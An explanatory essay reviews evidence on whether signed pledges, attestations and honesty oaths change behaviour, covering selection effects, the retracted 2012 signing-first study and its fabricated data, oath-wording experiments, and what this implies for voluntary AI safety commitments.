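# Do signed pledges and attestations change behaviour? The evidence, and what it means for AI safety commitments

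## What a signed pledge is and how to tell whether it changed anything

In a signed pledge, a person or an organisation promises to behave in a certain way and puts a name to the promise. Schools, employers, charities and governments collect pledges, and many also collect signed statements that the signer has already followed some rule. The practice is cheap, which probably explains much of its popularity. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied whether signing changes behaviour, and their findings vary a good deal with the kind of signature.

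The same question matters for AI policy, because AI safety rests largely on promises that companies have signed. Most efforts to manage the risks of AI are still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an independent expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices law. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a policy on how a developer will test its frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. More recently, six companies signed a one-page White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports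 that they are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December. If signing doesn't change what companies do, much of the present system only records what they already intended to do.

### Pledges, attestations, codes and commitments

A pledge is a promise about the future. A student who fills in a card promising to vote next month has made one, and so has a company that publicly adopts a promise without anyone signing it. An attestation is a signed statement that something is already true, such as a taxpayer's signed declaration that "these figures are complete". Because an attestation is already true or false when it is signed, an inspector with the right records could check it. Whether someone has kept a pledge can only be checked later, and a person who breaks one may have sincerely intended to keep it.

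Many forms contain both an attestation and a pledge. An employee who signs a firm's rules on AI tools typically confirms having read them and promises to follow them, but can keep that promise without having read the rules.

An honesty oath is a pledge to be truthful, made just before a task in which the person could gain by lying, such as reporting their own score on a quiz with a cash prize. An honor code is an institution's written rules on honesty, which members agree to follow and often to enforce among themselves. For example, it may let university students take exams unsupervised, on the understanding that they will neither cheat nor ignore a classmate who does. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law requires it to make or keep, such as a bank's promise to cut the emissions it finances to net zero. A signatory is a person or organization that has signed any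 of these.

### What a signature could do

The simplest possibility is that signing reminds people of a rule when they are tempted to break it. Somebody filling in an insurance form knows that inflating a claim is wrong but may not be thinking about it at the time. If so, a signature at the top of the form should work better than one at the bottom, and a well-known 2012 paper reported this result. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect in five related experiments, or in a large replication (a repeat of a study to see whether its result holds) whose plan was registered in advance. Five of its seven authors had also written the 2012 paper. The reminder idea is plausible but, at least in this form, poorly supported.

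A signature can also create a promise that the signer wants to keep. The laboratory evidence for this is better. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008), 192 students in Jena, Germany, played a game in pairs. They exchanged short messages, and the computer then picked one player in each pair to decide about money. The decider could take €14 and leave the other player nothing, or take €10 and give the other a five-in-six chance of €12. Most players had promised the generous choice in their messages. The computer then gave half of the deciders a new partner, without telling the partner, and let these deciders read the new partner's earlier conversation with somebody else.

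Deciders who had made a promise chose generously in 73% of cases when they still faced the person they had promised, and in 54% when they had been switched to a stranger who had received the same promise from someone else. The partners could not know about the switch, and the deciders' guesses about what their partners expected did not differ significantly between the two situations. Fear of disappointing someone therefore does not explain the gap, and Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word for its own sake.

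This is a favourable setting for promises, though, because the words were specific, the deciders had typed them minutes earlier, and one particular person had read them. A company's pledge to the public has few of these features, and it is unclear whose promise it is once the executive who signed it has left. People can also escape a promise by denying that they made it. Costa, Schaffner and Prevost (2018), in *Walking the walk?*, mention a study of school pupils in which 82% of those who pledged sexual abstinence and then had sex denied ever having pledged. Commitments to recycle or save energy are a standard tool in environmental research. Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment and Behavior Change*, pooled the existing studies and called the idea promising but the results mixed.

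A public signature also lets other people check whether the signer kept the pledge, and failing in front of them is worse than failing in private. For a company, those people might be journalists, investors or its own staff. They can only check if the wording is specific enough. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made from 2023 onwards, but phrases such as "protecting children" were hard to score because the text set no standard for what would be enough.

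Some signatures create legal liability. A taxpayer who signs a false return can face prosecution, and the signature makes it harder to plead ignorance because it ties a named person to a particular statement on a particular date. In such cases the threat of a penalty may cause most of the change in behaviour, so evidence that signatures with legal force work is weak evidence that signatures without it do.

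Finally, a signature may change nothing, because the people who sign are those who would have complied anyway. This possibility makes the evidence hardest to interpret, since the signers' compliance makes the pledge look effective.

### Why signers can look better when signing does nothing

Suppose 100 firms are asked to sign a pledge to follow a safety rule. Forty of the firms are careful, and 80% of those follow the rule. The other 60 are careless, and 30% of those follow it. Thirty careful firms and 10 careless ones sign, and signing has no effect on any firm's behaviour.

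| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Firms that comply | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed (40) | 30 | 10 | 24 + 3 = 27 | 67.5% |
| Did not sign (60) | 10 | 50 | 8 + 15 = 23 | 38.3% |

In the example, signers comply at 67.5% and non-signers at 38.3%, but the pledge causes none of this 29-point gap. The gap is a selection effect, a difference between signers and non-signers that existed before anyone signed. The effect of a pledge is the difference between what signers do and what they would have done without signing, which is called the counterfactual. That effect is zero in the example because signers would have behaved the same way without the pledge. In practice, nobody observes the counterfactual directly.

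Real pledges show this pattern. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* describes a university course in which students could pledge to avoid meat for 24 hours. Of those who later said they had pledged, 75% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 37% of those who said they had not. Pledging might have caused part of that difference, since people sometimes bring their opinions into line with what they have done, but it probably didn't cause most of it.

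Something similar may explain the AI companies' scores. Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0% on their measure, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The two-month head start hardly explains the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. They guess that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

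Selection can also make signers look worse. In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Marques-Ibanez and Verner (2024) found that the European banks most likely to sign climate commitments were the largest ones and those already most exposed to polluting industries. A simple comparison of lending books could then make a useful pledge look useless. Sometimes there is little sorting at all. In Vanberg's game, the players who made promises were not the more generous ones. Among deciders paired with a stranger who had received a promise from someone else, 54% acted generously, whether or not they had made a promise of their own.

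### Random assignment, and what to do without it

The cleanest remedy is to choose the signers at random. If a lottery picks 50 of the 100 firms to sign, each half will contain, on average, 20 careful firms and 30 careless ones. If signing has no effect, each half will then comply at about 50% (16 careful firms plus 9 careless ones, out of 50), and the 29-point gap will disappear. Any gap too large to be explained by chance is the effect of signing.

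Costa and colleagues did this with voting. During the 2016 American elections, organisers recruited nearly 12,000 people on college campuses in Pennsylvania and Colorado. The researchers randomly assigned each recruiting shift to offer everyone either a card pledging to vote or a card asking for a reminder about the election. Both groups received a reminder before polling day, and the pledgers' reminder mentioned their pledge. The researchers then looked up who had voted. Pledging raised turnout by 3.7 percentage points overall and by 5.6 among people who had never voted before. Because the comparison group also signed a card and got a reminder, these figures measure what the pledge added to ordinary campaigning.

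Even here, selection could still bias the comparison, because people can decline to sign. If a pledge puts off less motivated people and a reminder card does not, the pledgers will again be the more motivated group. The Colorado figures show little sign of this, with 4,340 pledge cards from 91 shifts and 1,836 reminder cards from 37, or about 48 and 50 cards a shift. Experiments on the wording or form of a pledge need the same check. *From slacktivism to activism*, a set of studies of online pledges, compared how many people opted out under each method of signing.

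No government will choose at random which AI companies sign a safety commitment, so the next best test is to compare how conduct changes among firms that sign and firms that don't. Suppose that in the 100-firm example a newspaper scandal raises every firm's compliance by 10 points in the year of the pledge. Signers go from 67.5% to 77.5%, and if we looked only at them, we would attribute all 10 points to the pledge. But non-signers also rise by 10 points, and subtracting their rise from the signers' gives an estimated effect of zero. Sastry and colleagues made a similar comparison with the banks. Banks that had made climate commitments cut lending to the sectors they had targeted, but their lending changed no differently from that of other banks.

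Another method is to match each signer with a similar non-signer. Among careful firms, 24 of the 30 signers and 8 of the 10 non-signers comply, which is 80% in both groups, so the apparent effect of signing disappears. In practice, a researcher can match on size, country or line of business, but databases rarely record how careful a firm is. The before-and-after method can mislead when a firm signs because it has just decided to change course, since it would then have improved faster than the others even without a pledge. Both methods also need reasonably similar non-signers, and there are few of these when nearly all the leading firms in an industry sign the same document.

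### Reading the size of an effect

Studies of pledges often use three statistical terms. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. A rise from 50% to 55% is 5 percentage points but also a 10% increase, so a modest result can sound large. The standardised effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around the average. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effects compatible with the data after allowing for chance, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies.

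The meat pledge shows how *d* is calculated. On the scale for agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, those who said they had pledged averaged 1.19 and the others −0.12, with a standard deviation of 1.48. Dividing the difference of 1.31 by 1.48 gives a *d* of 0.89, which is large. Effects of signing itself tend to be much smaller. The seven studies in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* point to a small benefit from oaths, and the researchers suspect that true effects across dishonesty research are smaller than decades of earlier papers suggested. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/*d*² people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect. That is 20 people at *d* = 0.89 and 400 at *d* = 0.2. Many older experiments were far too small to find effects of the size now thought likely.

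Confidence intervals help to distinguish a study that failed to detect an effect from one that shows there is little or no effect. A tiny study that finds no effect may have an interval running from a large harm to a large benefit, which settles very little. In a later version of the bank study, also titled *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez (2024) again found no sign that signing had changed lending, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

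However, an interval accounts only for chance. For the 29-point gap among the 100 firms, the usual formula gives an interval of roughly 10 to 48 points, which is well above zero even though the true effect of signing is zero.

### Keeping a promise and publishing evidence of it

All of this assumes that somebody knows who complied, and with companies the only evidence is usually what they choose to publish. Wang and colleagues broke the White House promises into 30 items and scored a company 1 on an item if they found public documentation from the company showing that it had complied, and 0 otherwise. A 0 can therefore mean that the company broke the promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and companies can have good reasons not to publish. For example, a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights,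 the numbers that make up a trained model, may help a thief. A 1 is also limited evidence, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even where the company's other conduct conflicted with it.

A pledge can increase disclosure without making conduct safer, so judging whether it worked means measuring the two separately. Suppose 50 of 100 firms follow a rule and 20 of those publish proof. After a pledge, the same 50 follow the rule, but 40 publish proof. A scorer working from public documents would see compliance double. More disclosure may still be worth having for its own sake. Wang and colleagues want companies to report regularly on what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge whether anything changed relative to what the companies would have done without the commitment.

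It helps, then, to ask who recorded the behaviour. Costa and colleagues took turnout from voter files, which the pledgers could not edit, although in Pennsylvania they could match only 55% of the cards to a file and counted the rest as non-voters. The evidence for the meat pledge came only from the students themselves. Of those who answered the questionnaire, 43% said they had pledged, and 33% said they had pledged and kept it. For companies, the closest equivalent to a voter file would be an external audit, in which a body outside the signatory's control checks compliance. An auditor who sees only the documents that the company selects is not in a much better position to judge compliance than a reader of its website.

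## Signing at the top of the form: a finding that failed

Most official forms ask for a signature at the bottom, after the person has filled in the figures. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, argued that this is too late. They suggested that people who have just lied quickly find ways to justify it to themselves, so a reminder of their standards has to come before the temptation. Moving the signature to the top also changes it from an attestation about figures already on the page to something closer to a pledge to report honestly.

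### The three experiments of 2012

In the first experiment, 101 students and university employees had five minutes to solve number puzzles, earning $1 for each one solved. They handed in their worksheets, went to a second room and filled in a mock tax return, on which they reported their earnings and claimed travel costs. It seemed to them that they could inflate both without anyone noticing, but a hidden code let the researchers match each return to its worksheet. One group signed at the top of the return, another at the bottom, and a third did not sign.

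Of those who signed at the top, 37% claimed more puzzles than they had solved, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who did not sign. Top signers also claimed less for travel, $5.27 on average against $9.62 for bottom signers.

The second experiment, with 60 people, used the same method and again found less cheating among top signers (37% against 63%). Participants then completed word fragments, some of which could become either an ethical word such as "moral" or a neutral one. Top signers produced more ethical words, which Shu and colleagues took as evidence that signing first had made them think about morality.

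The third experiment was the one that impressed people outside universities. A car insurer sent customers a form asking for the current mileage of their cars, with the statement "I promise that the information I am providing is true" to sign at either the top or the bottom. Customers had a reason to understate their mileage, since driving less means lower premiums. Across 13,488 completed forms, customers who signed at the top appeared to have driven 26,098 miles per car since their previous reading, about 10% more than the 23,671 for those who signed at the bottom. Nobody checked the odometers, but since the two versions had supposedly gone out at random, Shu and colleagues took the group reporting more miles to be more honest.

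### Why governments took it up

The idea was attractive mainly because it was cheap. Shu and colleagues cited an American tax gap of roughly $345 billion a year and noted that most forms already have a signature line, so an agency would only have to move it. BuzzFeed News reported that the insurance start-up Lemonade had customers sign an honesty pledge at the start of a claim. The Duke psychologist Dan Ariely, one of the five authors, became Lemonade's chief behavioural officer.

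The government trials were less encouraging. According to Kristal and colleagues, a British local authority compared signatures at the top and bottom of a form and found no significant difference. In Guatemala, researchers added a pop-up signature prompt before people began a tax form, but it did not increase tax collection. The one reported success came from the United States, where companies selling to the government declared higher sales after officials put a signature prompt at the start of a form. BuzzFeed News put the gain at $1.6 million in a quarter. But the usual form had no signature prompt, so this trial could not show that signing at the top works better than signing at the bottom.

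Nor was the change always cheap. One local government spent six months and $15,000 of staff time trying to make it.

### Six new studies

Max Bazerman, an author of the 2012 paper, worked with Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans to find out whether signing first also worked online. They assumed that the original claim was true. In their first study, people rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total, which determined how many raffle tickets they received. Honest reporting would have produced an average of about 13. Those who signed first reported an average of 14.76 and the others 14.48, so people cheated a little whether or not they signed first.

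In the next four studies, people unscrambled words for money. Some of the sets had no solution, so anyone who claimed to have solved too many had lied. When the effect kept failing to appear, the three researchers asked the other original authors to help repeat the first 2012 experiment, leaving out the group that signed nothing. They registered the plan in advance and recruited 1,235 people at four laboratory sites.

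The table gives the effect of signing first on the amount people reported, as a standardised effect size. A negative number means less cheating.

| Study | People | Task | *d* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, experiment 1 | 101 | Number puzzles | −1.05 (−1.55 to −0.53) |
| 2012, experiment 2 | 60 | Number puzzles | −0.53 (−1.04 to −0.01) |
| 2020, study 1 | 444 | Dice | 0.11 (−0.09 to 0.30) |
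| 2020, study 2 | 408 | Scrambled words | −0.01 (−0.20 to 0.18) |
| 2020, study 3 | 442 | Scrambled words, online | 0.05 (−0.14 to 0.24) |
| 2020, study 4 | 743 | Scrambled words, online | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.10) |
| 2020, study 5 | 2,522 | Scrambled words, online | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.09) |
| 2020, study 6 | 1,235 | Repeat of 2012, experiment 1 | −0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) |

The last row probably contains a misprint, because an interval from −0.07 to 0.15 is centred on +0.04. This makes no practical difference because either figure is close to zero and far from −1.05.

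The 2012 laboratory groups had about 30 people each, enough by the 16/*d*² rule to reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.7 or larger. The repeat had about 600 in each group, enough by the same rule to detect an effect of roughly 0.16 (Kristal and colleagues put the smallest detectable effect at 0.10). In the repeat, 56% of the comparison group over-reported, so there was plenty of cheating for a signature to prevent.

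One objection is that the first five studies used ordinary participation forms, on which nobody expects a signature in any particular place. Partly for that reason, the sixth used the original tax return. The researchers also varied the sums at stake, compared handwritten with typed signatures, and recruited both laboratory volunteers and online workers, but the result did not change. Altogether, 5,794 people took part. Kristal and colleagues advised governments to drop the technique.

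### How analysts showed that the mileage data were fabricated

Kristal and colleagues reanalysed the data from the insurance experiment, without repeating it, and found that the two groups had differed before the experiment began. The cars of customers in the bottom-signing group had already been driven an average of 75,034 miles, and those in the top-signing group 59,693. With groups this large, random assignment should rarely leave a gap of more than about 1,700 miles. This gap was over 15,000 miles, about six times the effect that the 2012 paper had reported. Kristal and colleagues suggested that the random assignment had failed, and they posted the data online.

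A team of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found a bigger problem. They took it to Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons, business-school academics who published the evidence on their blog, Data Colada, in August 2021.

The analysts began with the number of miles driven between the two readings. In real data, most people drive a moderate distance and a few drive a great deal. In this file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was equally common. For the first car on each policy, 1,339 customers had driven between 45,000 and 50,000 miles and none had driven more. A random number generator with a maximum of 50,000 would produce this pattern, and they could not think of an innocent explanation.

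Next they looked at rounding, which is common when people write down large numbers by hand. The earlier readings contained many multiples of 100 and 1,000, but the readings supposedly collected in the experiment contained no more than chance would produce. Shu and colleagues had looked at last digits in 2012, to check whether bottom signers were simply estimating more. They found that 20.8% of bottom signers' readings and 19.9% of top signers' ended in 0 or 5, and were reassured that the two figures were similar. But 20% of random numbers end in 0 or 5, so both figures should have been higher.

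The earlier readings were suspicious too. For the first car, half were in Calibri and half in Cambria, with 6,744 in each font. The analysts found that customers in Calibri closely matched customers in Cambria. For example, 22 Calibri customers had four cars, and each had a Cambria counterpart whose four readings were all higher by less than 1,000 miles. None of a million simulations produced two halves this similar by chance. Only the Calibri readings showed the usual rounding.

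All of this is consistent with a simple method of fabrication. Suppose the real file had a customer with 42,000 miles. Someone copied the row and added a random number up to 1,000 to the mileage, creating a second customer with, say, 42,617 miles. They then added a random number up to 50,000 to each customer's mileage to invent the new reading. The analysts could not tell from the file how the difference between top and bottom signers got into it, or who was responsible.

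### The retraction and the authors' accounts

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted the paper on 13 September 2021. According to Bazerman's account, reported in The Duke Chronicle (2021), the journal had already raised the possibility of retraction after the 2020 study. He and Lisa Shu were in favour, but the other three authors were not.

BuzzFeed News reported that all five authors agreed the data appeared fraudulent, and that all except Ariely said they had played no part in collecting them. Bazerman said he had questioned the "implausible data" in an early draft and accepted a co-author's assurance that they were accurate. Shu said the group had worked from "assumed trust". Nina Mazar and Francesca Gino both said they had never been in contact with the insurer.

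Ariely was the only author who had dealt with the insurer, The Hartford. He denied fabricating anything and implied that the company was responsible. The Hartford said in Planet Money's *Did two honesty researchers fabricate their data?* (2023) that somebody had altered its data after it gave them to Ariely and before publication. Duke University investigated for almost three years. Ariely wrote in *About the investigation of my work* (2024), a statement that Duke approved, that the committee had found no evidence that he falsified data or knowingly used false data, but had concluded that he should have done more to keep faulty data out of the paper. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) describes a second retraction this September, of a 2002 paper in which Data Colada had found signs of tampering. Ariely said he was not sure how it had happened.

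The laboratory half of the 2012 paper is also in dispute. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023), a post on the Data Colada blog, examined the first experiment, which had 101 participants. The spreadsheet was sorted by group and participant number except for a few rows. Excel keeps a hidden record of the order in which it calculates formulas, and moving a row does not change its place in that record. According to the record, participant 7, listed among those who signed at the bottom, had once been between participants 3 and 10 in the no-signature group. The out-of-place rows had some of the most extreme results in the direction the authors had predicted. The bloggers concluded that someone had moved participants between groups by hand, and wrote that Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analysing these data.

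Gino, who was then a professor at Harvard Business School, denies misconduct. In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper* she wrote that the bloggers and Harvard were both wrong. In March 2023, a Harvard committee had already upheld all five allegations it examined, four of them unanimously (Amabile, Kaplan and Cole, 2023, *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*). The committee split over the 2012 signing paper, according to Poets&Quants (2024). Gino had suggested to the committee that somebody else tampered with her data. The Harvard Crimson identified the person she named as Mazar, who said the claims had "no basis in reality".

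Gino sued Harvard in 2023, and the university revoked her tenure in May 2025. On 2 November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims. He stressed that he had not decided whether she committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked him to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). Harvard's counterclaim, which accuses her of defamation and of giving investigators a falsified dataset, is still pending.

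The case against signing first would hold even if nobody had tampered with the laboratory data, because the replication with 1,235 people is much stronger evidence than the original experiment with 101.

### A second moral reminder, and what the failure leaves open

The best-known experiment on moral reminders used the Ten Commandments. As *Can Priming Legal Consequences and the Concept of Honesty Decrease Cheating* describes it, half of 450 people tried to recall the commandments and the other half tried to recall ten books they had read at school, before a task that gave them a chance to cheat. The people who recalled books cheated moderately, while those who recalled the commandments did not cheat at all, although nobody could remember all ten. Ariely and colleagues published the result in 2008, and BuzzFeed News reported that an outside team later failed to replicate it. In 2024 the *Journal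 of Marketing Research* attached a warning to the 2008 paper about whether its results would replicate.

However, Kristal and colleagues compared signing at the top of a form with signing at the bottom, and that comparison can't show whether signing itself reduces cheating. If, for example, half of all people cheat on a form with no signature, and a signature anywhere on it cuts this to 30%, the comparison would find no difference even though signing works.

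Evidence on signing against not signing was thin in 2020. Neither the first 2012 experiment nor the dice study found a difference between signing at the bottom and not signing. The original authors also had an unpublished experiment in which people who signed first cheated less than people who saw no honesty statement. In *Collective Honesty?*, 2 of 20 people who signed at the top of a receipt over-reported, compared with 9 of 23 who did not sign. The researchers called this a replication of the 2012 result, but the groups were small and the study did not test where the signature goes. Kristal and colleagues said they were making no claim about oaths, honor codes or honesty statements in general. A later experiment addressed that question directly by comparing 21 honesty oaths with no oath.

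## Honesty oaths: a test of 21 wordings, and the Dutch bankers' oath

Researchers had tested honesty oaths many times before 2024, but with different wordings in different games, so it was hard to say why some worked and others did not. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, compared 21 wordings with no oath in a single game. A group of 44 researchers proposed the oaths and chose which to test. The players were 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Two of the 30 authors, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely, had also worked on the retracted 2012 signing paper.

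### One participant's choices and pay

The game imitates a tax return. Participants sort numbers, earning more for working faster, and then report their income. The researchers take 35% of the reported income and give it to the Red Cross. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a later study that adapted the game, participants receive their reported income minus the tax, plus any income they did not declare.

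Suppose a participant earns £1 and pays 35% tax on whatever they report. Reporting all of it leaves 65p, reporting 40p leaves 86p, and reporting nothing leaves the whole £1. Nobody punishes a false report, so a person who cared only about money would report nothing. Zickfeld and colleagues measured tax compliance, the percentage of income that a person reports, which is 100, 40 and 0 for these three choices.

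Participants in the oath groups also took an oath, either before the sorting or just before reporting their income. Some ticked a box and others typed out the whole text. About 980 people took each oath, and 953 took none.

The real sums were smaller than £1. According to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, under-reporting cost the Red Cross 14% of the tax due, or about $930 in total. That implies average earnings of about 88 cents, so the average participant could gain at most about 31 cents by lying.

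### The wordings that worked

Three-quarters of the participants were completely honest, which left limited room for improvement. Compliance averaged 82.3% without an oath and 86.2% across the oath groups. Ten of the 21 oaths raised compliance by a statistically significant amount, between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points.

The best oath cut the share of people who lied from 31.3% to 18.5%, and the share of tax lost from about 22% to 11.6%. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 17 points for the 12.8-point fall in lying, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the best of 21 oaths probably benefited from some luck, and I expect a repeat to find a smaller effect.

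The table shows some of the wordings and their results, as reported by Scientific American and by Young (2025) in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*

| What the oath stressed | Example wording | Raised compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact behaviour | honest information "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | Yes, the most |
| The rule | "I understand that misreporting is forbidden in this study" | Yes, second most |
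| Honesty as all-or-nothing | "Either the reporting is honest or it is not" | Yes |
| Other people's views | "most people agree that reporting honestly is the right thing to do" | Yes, modestly |
| The signer's character | "I am an honest person" | No |
| Trust in general | "Honesty fosters trust in society" | No |

Oaths that mentioned guilt also failed, while one that spelled out the loss to the Red Cross succeeded. Most of the effective wordings made clear what would count as lying, which makes it harder to misreport a figure and still feel honest. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that "subtle hints are not sufficient".

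The wording "I am an honest person" had no significant effect, although the theory behind the 2012 signing paper and the Ten Commandments experiment predicts that this kind of moral reminder should help. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) suggests that appeals to character might work better in public than in a private online task. One of the school's professors is an author of the oath study.

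The wording of the oath mattered more than how people took it. Typing it out helped with two of the oaths, including the most effective one, but not on average. Oaths taken just before the income report did slightly better than oaths taken before the sorting task. IESE Business School notes that this difference was not statistically significant, though Scientific American presents it as real.

Zickfeld and colleagues asked experts and laypeople to predict which oaths would be most effective. Neither group could, although the experts came closer. An organisation that writes its own pledge without testing it is therefore relying on weak intuitions. Specialists had chosen the 21 oaths, yet 11 of them made no detectable difference.

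### Is it the promise or the instruction?

An oath that says misreporting is forbidden also tells participants about the rule. People playing an online game for small sums might reasonably have doubted that misreporting was forbidden. The 21-oath experiment had no group that read the rule without promising anything, so it cannot separate the effect of promising from the effect of learning the rule.

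In an earlier experiment, *Truth Telling Under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) had a computer roll a die and show the result to only one of two players, the sender. The sender reported the number to the other player, truthfully or not, and the other player then chose a number. In one version, both players received 20 if the chosen number matched the die. Otherwise, the sender received 21 and the other player 15, so a successful lie gained the sender 1 and cost the other player 5. Each sender also played three other versions, including one in which a lie benefited both players.

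Before entering the laboratory, 120 of the 240 senders were offered a "solemn oath" to tell the truth throughout the experiment. Signing was voluntary, and 115 signed. Separately, half of all the senders read neutral instructions and half read instructions that called a false message a lie. The table shows the share of false messages.

| Instructions | No oath | Oath |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 34.2% | 30.4% |
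| Called a false message a lie | 25.4% | 17.1% |

With neutral instructions, the small fall in lying under oath could easily have been chance. With blunt instructions, the oath cut lying by a third, and the number of senders who never lied rose from 14 of 60 to 32 of 60. The paper's abstract reports a 50% fall, but this matches the combined effect of the oath and the blunt instructions, a fall from 34.2% to 17.1% to which each contributed about half.

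So the promise seems to add something to the instruction if the rule is clear. Response times may help explain why. With neutral instructions, senders who lied under oath took a median of 37 seconds to choose their message, against 31 seconds for liars who had not taken an oath. Jacquemet and colleagues infer that the oath-takers knew they were lying but took the neutral wording to mean that lying was allowed. That is plausible, but a six-second delay is indirect evidence of what people were thinking.

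### Larger stakes, and other people in the room

The 21-oath experiment tested oaths in a favourable setting. The stakes were tiny, the oath came shortly before the choice, and there were no colleagues to please or rivals to beat. The volunteers were also people who do online studies for money, although the 2019 laboratory experiment shows a similar pattern.

The effect seems to survive larger stakes. Ekström, Bjorvatn and colleagues (2025), in *Making a promise increases the moral cost of lying*, offered a prize of $100, roughly 300 times the most that a typical player could gain in the tax game. The 7,200 participants, in Norway and the United States, privately guessed how a die would land and then reported whether they were right. Nobody could identify individual liars, but honest players should win only about one time in six, so the researchers could estimate how many people lied from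 the excess of winners. Urban (2025), in *Why a Simple Promise Makes People More Honest*, reports that about 28% of the comparison group lied and that a promise to report truthfully cut this by 7 percentage points. The promise had no effect when the form had "Yes" already selected, or when it was accompanied by the words "We trust you".

An experiment with advisers and investors suggests that a compulsory oath can have some value. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023), in *Why do oaths work?*, gave each adviser three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star. The adviser reported the number of stars to an investor, who decided whether to invest. The computer then drew one of the three cards, and the investment paid off only if that card had a star. The adviser earned more whenever the investor invested, so advisers with few stars had an incentive to exaggerate.

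Suppose an adviser has one star. Claiming three is risky because drawing a blank card would prove the claim false, but claiming two is safe because a blank card might just be bad luck.

About 10% of advisers told the truth every time without an oath. A compulsory oath raised this to about 40% when investors did not know about it, and to about 75% when they did. Under the public oath, the share of advisers who told lies that a blank card could expose fell from 71% to 12%, and the share who told safe lies fell from 87% to 23%. A compulsory oath can therefore work, at least when the listener knows about it and the person has to make it personally, rather than just leave a pre-ticked box alone.

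*Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2026), a newer version of the paper, looks at the advisers who broke the oath. They mostly avoided claims that a card could disprove, even when neither the investor nor the experimenter could connect a lie to a person. The researchers take this to mean that oath-breakers want to avoid clear proof to themselves that they are liars. If so, a vague oath has a further weakness, because hardly any conduct would clearly break it. Investors did not keep trusting sworn advisers who lied as often as unsworn ones.

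In real workplaces, an oath may also have to compete with other loyalties. The meta-analysis *Committed (dis)honesty* (2024) pooled 445 results from 121 articles. Honesty oaths and pledges increased honest behaviour, with a standardised effect of 0.27 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.36), while feeling committed to other people reduced it by 0.17. The researchers found some sign of publication bias, the tendency for journals to print successes and leave out failures, so the true benefit of oaths may be smaller. An earlier draft, *Committed Dishonesty* by Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues, discusses why loyalty might reduce honesty. For example, colleagues can supply each other with excuses, and each can feel less responsible when several people share the blame.

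Across the seven experiments in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, the estimated effect of an oath was only *d* = 0.13. People who had both a partner and an oath lied slightly less than the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the 16/*d*² rule, a study needs about 220 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.27 and about 950 to detect one of 0.13, so small samples may explain much of the disagreement among oath experiments.

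### Who responds, and for how long

Oaths may not affect the people who do the most damage. In the tax games in *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2020), an oath reduced the number of people who hid part of their income but left the number of chronic liars unchanged. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* reports a more encouraging result from online workers, who flipped a coin ten times and reported the number of heads. About 18% of those who had sworn nothing claimed ten heads, compared with 12.9% of those under oath. Only about one honest person in a thousand should get ten heads. The evidence conflicts on whether oaths affect the worst liars, and the two experiments differ in so many ways that I wouldn't put much weight on either alone.

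The coin experiment also tested an attestation. After reporting, the people who had sworn nothing were asked whether they would swear that their figure was true, and 69 of 685 refused. The refusers had claimed 8.50 heads on average and the signers 6.08, compared with an expected average of 5 for honest reports. The request came too late to change what anyone had reported, so the whole gap is a selection effect. A refusal would still help an inspector decide whose report to check first, though many of the signers had cheated too.

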